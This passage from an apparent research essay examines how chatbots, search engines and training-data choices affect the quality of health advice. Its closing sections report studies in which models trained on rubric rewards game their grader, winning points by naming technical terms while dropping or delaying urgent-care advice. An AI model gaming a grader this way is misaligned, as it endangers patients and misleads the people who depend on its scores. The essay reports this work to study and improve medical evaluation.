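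*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One let users decide what to mention, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed users before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. Two of these four used standard questions from medical training and had the right diagnosis among their top five 78% of the time. The two that chose their own questions did so 72% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

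Accuracy here means agreement with the diagnosis participants said a healthcare provider had given them, and only 1,228 participants reported one. The chatbots also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations, although those clinicians couldn't ask questions. The evidence that interviewing helps is convincing because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. But they scored only the chatbot's list and didn't score what people concluded from it.

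The results from Bean and colleagues suggest why that matters. Suppose that an interview let the chatbot name a relevant condition 95% of the time, as the models did alone, instead of 69%. If users kept the right answer as often as before, about half the time (34.5/69), their score would be

0.5 × 95% ≈ 48%

Under these assumptions, better questions would only bring chatbot users roughly level with the control group, who used a search engine or the NHS website. A good interview might also produce a shorter, clearer list, which would make the right answer easier to keep.

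*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two structured versions that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the structured versions more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. The trial surveyed people right after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether their appointments went better. Preparing for an appointment is a safer use of a chatbot than deciding whether to make one, since a doctor can correct the chatbot's mistakes.

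The closest match to Bean's comparison is a Chinese trial comparing DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. Participants make a first guess without help, so the results could show how often each tool changes people's minds and how often they end up right.

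### One answer instead of ten links

People who read a single chatbot answer can't see where its sources disagree the way they could on a results page. They lose more if they would have compared the sources.

White and Horvitz cite a survey in which 75% of people who looked up health information didn't check things like its source and date. They also cite a study in which people in focus groups said a credible source was important, but many participants largely ignored the source when they searched. In the trial by Martin and colleagues, none of the patients clicked on a condition that Google listed to learn more about it. People who don't open links on a results page seem unlikely to open the ones under a chatbot's answer, which already appears to settle the question.

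A results page can still help people who never compare sources, because they may recognise a name. In Bean's control group, many participants who used a search engine ended up on the NHS website. Users can choose that site if they know the NHS is a good place to look, even if they can't judge medical claims. A chatbot could retrieve the same page, but the user would have to rely on it to choose the page and report it properly.

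Using a chatbot may also increase trust without improving decisions. Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical use, even though they had named fewer relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues found no such difference for the other two models. Going by the study's design, participants weren't told whether their answers were right, so they may have had only a pleasant conversation to judge by.

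### False reassurance and unnecessary care

With chatbots, the greater danger may be that people worry too little. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, on scenarios with a known level of urgency. According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, its advice was right for 93% of routine cases and 76.9% of urgent ones, but only 48.4% of emergencies. For the rest of the emergencies, it recommended slower care. When no medical attention was needed, it was right in 35.2% of cases and often suggested unnecessary care in the others.

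A chatbot that tended to tell everyone to see a doctor soon would produce this pattern, scoring well on moderately urgent cases and poorly on the least and most urgent ones. It could worry people with minor complaints and reassure people in danger. Few of Google's AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby care advised seeing a professional, which is a related weakness.

Other people's opinions also affected the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that when friends or relatives in a borderline scenario played down the symptoms, the odds that ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation were 11.7 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. If it would otherwise have changed its advice in 10% of such cases, this would raise the figure to about 57%, though the estimate is imprecise and could be anywhere from 29% to 80%. People would rarely type "my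 husband thinks it's nothing" into a search engine, but they naturally include it when they describe their situation to a chatbot.

Bad advice does harm only if people follow it. Before searching, participants in Levine and Mehrotra's study recognised 87% of emergencies as needing care at least the same day, and most kept their first triage decision after searching. The reluctance to change a decision that leads people to ignore a chatbot's good advice may also protect some of them from bad advice. It would protect them less if they trusted the chatbot more than search results.

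According to Advisory Board (2026), a US healthcare research firm, OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect normal use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context. That is a fair criticism of a test without real users, but Bean's participants could send as many messages as they liked, and many still left out important details. In Breda's study, accuracy improved when the chatbot asked the questions, so OpenAI's objection is strongest if ChatGPT Health asks about missing symptoms before it tells someone to wait.

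## Search engines' source rules and the selection of training data

Because many people never check who published a health page, search companies refuse some sources, rank others lower and label a few as trustworthy. A chatbot's answer gives people even less reason to check, but developers can do much the same as search companies when they choose text for a pretraining corpus.

| Action | In search | In a pretraining corpus |
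|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Refuse ads for unproven treatments, keep spam out of the index | Block websites or words, apply a quality filter |
| Demote | Rank a site's pages lower | Sample a source's pages less often |
| Label | Display a seal or publisher label | Attach the web address to the text during training |

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported gains from filtering training data for quality, adjusting sampling weights and attaching web addresses to the text. They measured general knowledge, reasoning and toxic language, but did not test whether the resulting models answered health questions better.

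### Seals for health websites

The best-known seal was HONcode, from the Health On the Net Foundation (HON) in Geneva. Websites that followed HON's code of conduct could display a certificate. The Australasian Menopause Society's *HON Affiliation* lists some of the code's principles. For example, medically qualified people must write any medical advice unless the site clearly says otherwise, and the information should support a patient's relationship with their doctor, not replace it. Like the JAMA benchmarks, these rules cover how a site presents its information, so a site could follow them and still be wrong about a treatment.

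*Setting the Public Agenda for Online Health Search* (Greenberg, D'Andrea and Lorence, 2004) reviewed the early evidence on quality seals and codes for health websites. Consumers did not routinely look for certificates. In one study, participants never opened a site's "about us" page or its disclaimers, and in another, nearly half of consumers judged a site's credibility partly by its visual design. Credibility features were only weakly associated with accuracy. Nobody had studied whether following a code changed websites. The review came partly from URAC, which accredited health websites itself and so had little reason to understate the value of seals.

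A seal that readers ignore could still help if a search engine used it to choose results. In the vaccination experiment by Allam and colleagues, students' knowledge improved significantly only when their results came from health agencies and certified sites. The experiment can't separate the effects of the certificates and the agencies, but it suggests that a certificate may help more when software uses it to select results than when readers see it on a page. Greenberg and colleagues mentioned using seals to select results only as a theoretical possibility.

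HON announced in September 2022 that it would close that December. In the forum post *Differentiating reliable information from misinformation*, Pakenham-Walsh (2025) quotes a former World Health Organization official who had heard from HON's director more than a year earlier that a lack of funding might force it to close. The Australasian Menopause Society, which held HON's certificate for 17 years, says it still follows the principles, but HON no longer checks whether it does. A similar British scheme, the PIF TICK, continues. Pakenham-Walsh points out that such schemes assess how a publisher produces its content, and suggests that AI might be able to assess the content itself.

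### Google's standards for health pages

Google has stricter standards for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, on which poor information could damage someone's health, finances or safety. According to Search Engine Land (2022), Google revised the definition in July 2022 so that the people who rate its search results consider how much harm a page could do rather than its industry or subject. In the raters' manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), when to go to the emergency room is a clear example of such a topic, while how often to replace a toothbrush may not be one, because a slightly wrong answer is unlikely to matter.

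Raters examine the page and then search for what independent sources say about the site and the author. They are supposed to trust those sources over the site's description of itself, and to treat a manufacturer's praise for its own product as a conflict of interest. Health advice that contradicts well-established expert consensus gets the lowest rating if it could cause serious harm or keep someone from a life-saving treatment, even if the publisher seems expert or official. One of the manual's examples is the claim that lemons cure cancer.

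Because the rule requires harm, it can miss false claims about mild remedies. A page recommending evening primrose oil for eczema contradicts the evidence, but the oil is unlikely to hurt anyone seriously, so a rater could reasonably give the page a higher score. Raters also have limited time to research each claim and don't need medical training, so they may miss a respected publisher's mistake.

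Google uses ratings to evaluate and improve its search system, and no rating directly moves a page up or down. In Google's account, raters often compare two sets of results for the same query, one from the current search engine and one from a version with a proposed change. Their scores help Google decide whether the change is an improvement, and also provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Google had more than 10,000 raters at the time of that account and had made over 4,800 changes to search in the previous year. A low score for one page about stem cells can therefore affect thousands of similar pages, but only if engineers find a change that distinguishes those pages from better ones. Google's account contains no figures on whether health results became more accurate.

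The best-known change to health rankings came on August 1, 2018. Search marketers named it the "Medic" update because so many of the sites that gained or lost traffic were about health. Google described it as a broad update of the kind it makes several times a year. The swings in traffic show how quickly a search engine can demote a site, but not whether the sites that rose were more accurate. We can't determine that by comparing studies of health results from before and after the update either, because their methods differ too much.

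In September 2019, Google banned ads for unproven and experimental treatments, including most stem cell therapies. The ban covers only ads, so clinics offering these treatments can still appear in ordinary search results and among a chatbot's sources. YouTube, which Google owns, began labelling videos from accredited health organisations in 2021. As with HONcode, the label is based on the publisher's credentials, not on a check of each video.

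### Blocklists and quality filters

The simplest way to keep a bad source out of a corpus is to block its address. This works for large sites that developers already know about, but most sites are small. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted the sites in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. About 18,500 had more than 1,000 pages, while 14.7 million had fewer. Nobody can review that many small sites by hand, and the site of a small clinic or supplement shop is probably one of them.

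Developers rely on classifiers to select training data. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training collection, its makers had Llama 3 grade about 410,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small model to predict those grades, used it to score every page, and kept those scoring at least 3. The DCLM filter, which selected the web pages for OLMo 2, was trained to recognise text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

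As with Google's raters, a limited number of judgments produces software that can score everything. But Google's raters look outside a page to find out who is behind it, while these filters score only the text, so a clinic's clear, well-organised article on how stem cells repair the brain could get a high educational score whether or not the treatment works.

Wettig and colleagues tested both filters by using each to select about 30 billion tokens from the 200 billion and training one-billion-parameter models on them. The models' average score on nine general tests was 51.6% without a filter, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's and 55.1% with DCLM's. One of the tests, MMLU, includes medical questions among dozens of subjects, but the researchers report only its overall score.

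The researchers also tested where the gains came from. They sorted the pages into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as product pages. Then they matched each filter's mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. For FineWeb-Edu, this random selection achieved 84% of the average gain. The filter seems to help mainly by choosing more of certain kinds of page, such as encyclopedia-style articles about science, and much less by choosing better pages of the same kind. For health accuracy, choosing better pages of the same kind matters more, because the developer needs to keep the Cochrane review of a remedy and drop a seller's article about it.

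For DCLM's filter, the random selection achieved only 35% of the gain, so the choice of individual pages mattered more. But a page that reads like a GPT-4 conversation can still be inaccurate, since GPT-4 itself gave a fluent but wrong answer about evening primrose oil.

### What the filters remove

The researchers report the share of each topic and format before and after filtering. Since each filter kept about 15% of the text, we can estimate how much of each category survived:

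share kept ≈ 0.15 × (category's share after filtering / its share before)

Health pages made up 6.5% of the text before FineWeb-Edu's filter and 14.3% after it. The filter kept about 15% of all the text, so it kept about 33% of the health pages (0.15 × 14.3 / 6.5).

| Type of page | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's filter | Kept by DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 15% | 15% |
| Health (any format) | 33% | 18% |
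| Encyclopedia-style articles | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 54% | 27% |
| Personal blogs | 11% | 17% |
| Comment sections | 8% | 22% |
| Product pages | 5% | 4% |
| User reviews | 2% | 9% |

Both filters remove nearly all product pages, which should help with remedies that shops promote. Jia and colleagues estimated that Dolma contains 330 documents supporting magnet therapy for arthritis and 170 opposing it. If, hypothetically, 200 of the supporting documents were product pages and all the others were encyclopedia-style articles, FineWeb-Edu's filter would keep about 92 supporting and 107 opposing documents, and the supporting share would fall from 66% to 46%. If the sellers had written articles instead, the share would stay at 66%. Sellers have good reason to do so, because articles also attract visitors from search engines.

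Except for the row on health, the table covers all subjects, so it doesn't show how the filters treat health product pages or patients' blogs in particular. But it suggests that FineWeb-Edu's filter removes much of what patients write. In its guidelines, Google values a sincere forum discussion about coping with liver cancer treatment but leaves treatment options and life expectancy to experts. FineWeb-Edu's filter has no separate standard for experience, so a patient's account of a side effect can score poorly just because it doesn't read like a lesson.

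A model trained on little informal testimony might be worse at understanding how people describe their symptoms, though nobody has tested this for the two filters. Keeping such testimony also has drawbacks, since much of the text in Dolma that opposed the MMR vaccine came from personal experiences. DCLM's filter keeps comment sections at a higher rate than average, so developers who choose between the two filters are also deciding, perhaps unintentionally, how much informal testimony their model will learn from.

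Filtering pages by the words they contain can remove whole subjects from training data. The makers of C4 dropped any page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms, a rule that can also remove pages about contraception or sexually transmitted infections. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier study of C4, which found that filtering disproportionately removed some groups of pages, including some about health. This could do the most harm to people with a condition that few websites cover, because a model may have no other page about it to learn from.

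Blocking a false claim by its keywords could do even more damage. A rule that dropped every page mentioning a link between vaccines and autism would remove about 46,000 documents from Dolma that support the link and about 102,000 that dispute it, because writers usually have to repeat a myth to correct it. A better filter would classify each page by whether it supports or disputes the claim, as Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o do for small samples. FineWeb-Edu's method could be adapted for this. A large model would grade some pages for agreement with medical evidence, and a small model would learn to predict the grades for the rest. The small model would still have to judge the claim and not just the style, which is harder than judging educational value.

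### Sampling some sources less

A developer who doesn't want to remove a source can include less of it. This resembles a lower search ranking, because the pages remain but have less influence.

Two experiments show why the proportion of junk in training data matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that training models on seven junk tokens for every useful one cut their capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20, even when the useful facts appeared 100 times. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), researchers trained four existing models further on social media posts and found that a larger share of junk did more damage, whether they defined junk by engagement or by content quality. Neither experiment was about health, but a model could similarly fail to learn a correction that appears rarely in a corpus full of promotional text.

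Wettig and colleagues looked for the best proportions with a method called RegMix. They trained 512 very small models, each on a different mix of topics or formats, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to questions from two general tests. They fitted a statistical model to these results to estimate how untried mixes would do, and used it to search for the best mix. On 50 mixes not used to fit the statistical model, its ranking closely matched the actual one, with a correlation of about 0.9.

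The best mix of topics and formats raised the average score from 51.6% to 54.6%, slightly more than FineWeb-Edu's filter did. Combining the two raised it to 56.2%. Developers can therefore both adjust the proportions and filter within each category.

However, the definition of a good mix depended on the test. For MMLU, which resembles a set of school and professional exams, the method raised the share of health pages from 6.5% to 14.0%. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, it lowered the share to 5.1%. Neither test measures whether a model rejects false remedies. Developers could instead target health questions with known answers, such as those from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, but they would then need different questions for the final test.

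Weighting by topic alone wouldn't help much, because the health category includes pages from both agencies and sellers. Combining topics with formats gives 576 categories, so a developer could sample health product pages less and academic writing about health more. If this halved the sampling of Dolma's 5,000 documents supporting a link between fluoride and cancer and left that of the 3,200 opposing ones unchanged, the support ratio would fall from 61% to 44%. Real categories wouldn't separate the two sides so neatly, because blogs and news articles supplied many of the documents that support disputed claims and probably some of the corrections too.

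### Training with the source address attached

Readers of a results page can see that a claim comes from a shop, but a model in ordinary pretraining receives only the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) add the source back with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they placed each page's site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model learned to predict the text but not the site name. For the last 10%, they left out the site names so that the model would also work without them. When they skipped this last stage, the model did much worse on questions without a site name, scoring 28.8% on one science test instead of 44.1%.

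*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simplified formula for why a source label should help. Without a label, the model has to infer the kind of source f from the preceding text, and its prediction for the next word x is a weighted average:

p(x | text) = Σ p(x | text, f) × p(f | text)

Take an invented corpus with two kinds of source. Sellers' pages call evening primrose oil effective 90% of the time, and health agencies' pages do so 5% of the time. If a neutral question makes the model's next words 30% likely to follow the sellers' pattern, the probability of "effective" is

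0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 31%

A question like "How does evening primrose oil cure eczema?" sounds more like a seller's page. If it raises the probability of that source from 30% to 80%, the probability of "effective" rises to 73%. If a label identified the source as a health agency, the probability of "effective" would be 5% for both questions. This may partly explain why models supported disputed claims much more often when Jia and colleagues asked leading questions. It also suggests that source labels could reduce the problem, though nobody has tested that on health claims.

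The general results are encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. With MeCo, it averaged 56.7% on ten tests, against 55.7% with ordinary training, and matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. The test closest to health misinformation was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, some of them medical. MeCo raised that score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the ordinary model with more training reached 37.8%, and the researchers trained each model only once. They don't report scores for the medical questions separately.

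Putting a web address in the prompt can also change how a trained model answers. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia website before common-sense questions, the MeCo model answered 60.9% correctly. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it answered 53.6% correctly. Adding Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. A medical chatbot's operator could similarly put a health agency's address before every question, but this would only make the answers resemble that agency's pages, without checking whether they are correct.

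Training with page addresses still worked when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, so they concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping pages by source. The model can then learn that one group tends to recommend supplements and another tends to cite trials, but training doesn't establish which group is more reliable. The operator has to decide that, as Google does when it chooses which sites to rank higher.

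Later work tested other labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion, while quality scores and topics made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that quality scores do help if they are detailed enough. The researchers tested FineWeb-Edu's educational scores in two forms, rounded to whole numbers and with about ten times as many levels.

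| Label before each page | Average on nine general tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3% |
| Rounded quality score | 46.6% |

A seal such as HONcode would be an even coarser label, since a site either has it or doesn't. If the same pattern holds for health, marking pages as certified or uncertified would help less than naming the publisher. The differences are small, though, and a label that barely improves general scores might still matter for answers about one disputed treatment.

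Attaching web addresses to training text can also make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes tests with artificial languages in which models trained with labels became worse at inferring the type of text from a short passage, because they had relied on the label. Many health questions are only a few words long, so a chatbot trained this way might need the operator to supply a label each time.

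Some developers already attach such information. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model trained on text labelled with its content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) found that including the origin of news articles in training helped a model give answers suited to the right country, which would be useful for emergency numbers or vaccination schedules. The benefit was modest but consistent, and it went beyond the gain from giving the origin only with the question. The researchers also suggest labelling text with publication dates. A model might then learn that most favourable studies of evening primrose oil came before the large reviews that found no benefit.

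Labelling a page only when a chatbot retrieves it seems to have less effect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers added reliability labels to corrupted search results and told models to take the labels into account. In one set of results, models relied on the corrupted information 81.9% of the time without a label, 83.4% with a high-reliability label and 78.0% with a low-reliability label. Every model relied on it less with the low label than with the high one, but the low label still gave weak protection. Training with labels might teach models to use them better, though this experiment didn't test that.

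### How quickly a mistake can be corrected

A search engine can change its ranking within days, and Google makes thousands of changes a year. A chatbot that retrieves pages through the same ranking benefits from these changes right away, but a new training data filter or set of sampling weights affects only models trained afterwards. If a developer discovers that a filter has let through hundreds of clinics' articles on stem cells, removing them from the corpus doesn't change a model already trained on them.

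Excluding a good source is also harder to undo in training data than in search. A page that Google ranks too low is still on the web, and someone who knows its name can find it. If a filter wrongly removes a patient charity's page from the training data, the model learns nothing from that page, and users can't tell that it is missing. The developer may not notice either, because average scores on general tests can rise even when the model has learned less about a rare disease.

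Changes to a training-data filter also take longer to test than changes to search results. Google can show raters two results pages for the same query, but a developer has to train two models to compare two filters properly. Wettig and colleagues needed only 183 hours on a high-end chip to train each of their models, but those models had just one billion parameters. The researchers warn that it is uncertain how well their best proportions would transfer to larger models.

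## Re-ranking, grading and removal of health answers

Cleaning a training corpus helps only future models. Developers can improve the answers people get now by changing which pages the system retrieves for a question or by withdrawing bad answers. They can also grade a model's answers in post-training to change how it responds without rebuilding its training corpus.

### Vera, a re-ranker that favours correct pages

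A page that wrongly recommends a remedy can closely match a question about that remedy. *Vera* (2021) reports that ranking models trained only to find relevant pages may promote harmful ones, even when most of their training data is credible. To counter this, researchers at the University of Waterloo built Vera, a re-ranker that also takes into account what each page claims.

Pradeep, Ma and colleagues describe the first version in *H2oloo at TREC 2020*. A keyword search finds 1,000 pages. The system splits each page into overlapping six-sentence passages, and a relevance model picks the one that best matches the question. Another model labels that passage "true" if it supports the treatment, "false" if it argues against it, and "weak" if it does neither. The researchers trained this labelling model on assessors' judgments from the 2019 TREC track. Training took about 40 minutes on one of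 Google's AI chips.

The University of Waterloo's *Computer scientists create new search systems to limit COVID-19 misinformation* describes Vera as trained to tell correct information from dubious information. But the labels only record which side a passage takes. To know which side is right, Vera needs the correct yes-or-no answer as a separate input. Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, give the scoring rule, where t and f are the probabilities of "true" and "false":

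score = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (t − f), if the answer is yes

score = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (f − t), if the answer is no

They mostly set λ to 0.95. Even a small adjustment from the labels can reorder the most relevant pages, because their relevance scores are very similar. This invented example has two pages on evening primrose oil and eczema.

| Page | Relevance | Score if Vera is told "no" | Score if Vera is told "yes" |
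|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement shop (t = 0.90, f = 0.05) | 0.98 | 0.889 | 0.974 |
| Review of trials (t = 0.05, f = 0.90) | 0.95 | 0.945 | 0.860 |

With the correct answer, the review overtakes the shop. With the wrong one, the shop's lead grows.

In 2020, TREC supplied the correct answers to its questions. A relevance model that used the correct answer as its query, instead of the question, scored 0.51 for similarity to TREC's ideal list of helpful pages and 0.075 for similarity to its list of harmful ones. Ranking by the labels instead cut the harmful score to 0.015 but also lowered the helpful score to 0.45. When Pradeep and colleagues averaged the two rankings, the helpful score was 0.49 and the harmful score was 0.016. The questions were all about COVID-19, and the pages were news articles from the first four months of 2020.

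### Finding the answer before ranking the pages

In 2022, TREC withheld the answers because a real search engine would have to work without them. Pradeep and Lin tried several ways to compensate for the missing answers.

| Ranking method | Source of the answer | Helpful score | Harmful score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | None | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Relevance model | None | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
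| Relevance model, question rewritten as an answer | GPT-3 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Vera | GPT-3 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Vera | GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Vera | Official answers | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The relevance model found more helpful pages than the keyword search, but also more harmful ones. Most of the overall improvement came from predicting an answer with GPT-3 and rewriting the question to match it. If GPT-3 predicted "no", the system searched for something like "evening primrose oil does not help eczema", which favours pages that make that claim. Vera's labels added less.

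The retrieved pages were a poor source for that answer. Vera labelled the top 50 pages for each question, and choosing the side with the higher average gave the right answer to 34 of 50 questions. This method answered "yes" for 12 of the 25 treatments that don't work, reflecting the bias towards positive answers that White and others had found in search results. When GPT-4 answered from memory, after being given eight solved examples with explanations, it got 47 right, as many as an entry that used human judgment.

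Even with predicted answers, many harmful pages remained. In TREC's *Health Misinformation Track results* for 2022, 64% of the top ten pages from one automatic Vera system were useful and correct, and 15% were incorrect.

This method has a more basic problem in a chatbot, because retrieval is supposed to correct the model when its memory is wrong. If the model's own answer is used to choose the pages it reads, those pages will tend to confirm its mistakes. If GPT-4 had supplied Vera with its own answer on evening primrose oil, Vera would have ranked the supplement shops higher. The method is safer when the answer comes from outside the model, for example from a list of common questions that doctors have already settled. The chatbot could then give the doctors' answer directly and use Vera to choose pages for further reading.

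*Generating Effective Health-Related Queries for Promoting Reliable Search Results* describes a related approach that changes only the query. A language model writes short narratives about what a searcher needs, and these guide the creation of alternative queries intended to find more helpful pages and fewer harmful ones.

### Retrieval from approved medical sources

A developer can avoid judging each claim by letting the chatbot retrieve only from approved sources, such as health agencies, medical journals and textbooks. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, tested six models on 7,663 medical questions. Retrieval, mostly from medical collections, raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% correct to about 71%. But the questions had fixed answer choices, and the researchers didn't compare these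 collections with the open web.

An approved list keeps out most sellers, but it loses pages on topics that its sources don't cover. The accuracy figures from Amirshahi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when this is worthwhile. GPT-5 scored 98.7% with a helpful page and 81.6% with none, and would score about 90.4% if 15% of open-web pages were wrong. Suppose that approved pages are always correct and cover a share c of questions, and that the model answers the rest from memory. The approved list does better when

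81.6 + 17.1c > 90.4, or c > 0.51

The list would therefore need to cover just over half of the questions. For GPT-4.1, which was more accurate without a page and lost more accuracy from a bad one, covering about 2% would be enough. These thresholds are rough because they are based on 27 questions, and the list could miss rare conditions far more often than common ones.

Approved sources can also be wrong. A developer might reasonably approve the National Eczema Association, for example, whose page gives a hopeful account of evening primrose oil. Restricting retrieval to journal articles would bring back the lean towards positive findings that Hashavit and colleagues measured in PubMed, unless the system gave systematic reviews priority over small trials.

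Good sources can also make a model's answer less suited to the person asking, as retrieved passages seemed to do in tests by Sambara and colleagues. An accurate, approved page on removing splinters could still be the wrong one for someone with diabetes and an infected toe.

### How a HealthBench rubric works

Google's quality raters apply one manual to all pages, whereas HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has a separate rubric for each conversation. According to HTN (2025), physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 realistic conversations, and the model has to give the best possible reply to the user's last message. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, or about ten criteria per conversation.

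Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things an answer should avoid. A grader, itself a language model, decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is

score = points earned / total positive points

with anything below zero counted as zero. Here is an invented rubric for a parent who writes only that their baby has a fever, along with two possible answers.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
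|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | 10 | Yes | No |
| Asks the baby's age | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends fluids | 5 | No | Yes |
| Lists common causes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Gives a safe rule for fever medicine | 5 | No | No |
| Score | 35 | 15/35 = 43% | 20/35 = 57% |

The long answer scores higher even though it omits the advice that could matter most. Giving that advice more points would help in this case, but a model could still make up the lost points if the rubric had enough easy criteria.

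To train a model on the grader's scores, developers have the model write several answers to the same question. The grader scores each one, and software adjusts the model's weights to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. These scores change the model directly, whereas a Google engineer who sees search ratings rise can look at the new results and reject a change that has bad side effects. One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) ran for 300 steps with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, so software graded about 150,000 answers.

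### Gains from training on rubrics

The early results looked good. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
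| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Software-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In this test, the software's rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' when the software had a good reference answer to start from. Without one, the score was 32.0%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the medical knowledge in the reference answer, and that physicians may not have to write every criterion.

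But a model trained on rubrics has an advantage on a test that uses rubrics. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, set the rewards and also graded the main tests, so some of the improvement could reflect how it tends to grade. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) both trains and tests on HealthBench, using 4,000 conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. This split prevents the model from memorising the test questions, but the model can still learn to write the kind of answer that HealthBench rewards.

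Commercial products now score highly on related tests. The Decoder reports that on HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while physicians' written answers scored 43.7. OpenAI built both the product and the test, and The Decoder says it is unclear how much of the 11-point gap between the two GPT-5.4 scores comes from the product and how much from the way the test works. A high score for written answers also doesn't guarantee good triage. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health got the triage wrong in about half of the emergencies.

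### Answers that please the grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares some authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether models were exploiting the grader. One model graded answers during training, and three stronger models checked its decisions. The analysis focused on criteria that the trained model had only just begun to satisfy. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share of these new credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical grading mistakes were giving full credit when an answer met half of a criterion, or accepting a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

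A better grader solved only part of the problem. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. For HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76% and 23%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

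*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found an even sharper conflict when it trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it in two ways. "Coverage" was the model's ordinary HealthBench score. "Appropriateness" was measured with separate criteria that HealthBench's physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
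|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added-up criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on added-up criteria replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria. In another case, it didn't tell the user to call 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer. Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length wasn't the main cause.

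The researchers also edited answers from the untrained model to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore increase its reward by dropping the most important advice and adding a technical term.

As a partial remedy, the researchers grouped the criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. If the first two criteria in the invented fever rubric formed one group and the other four formed another, the short answer would keep its 15 points and the long one would get none, because it misses a criterion in each group. The researchers also added conditions that cancel a group's points, such as delaying urgent care. With both changes, the model's reply to the parent fell to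 5,300 characters and met both criteria, but its appropriateness remained far below that of the untrained model.

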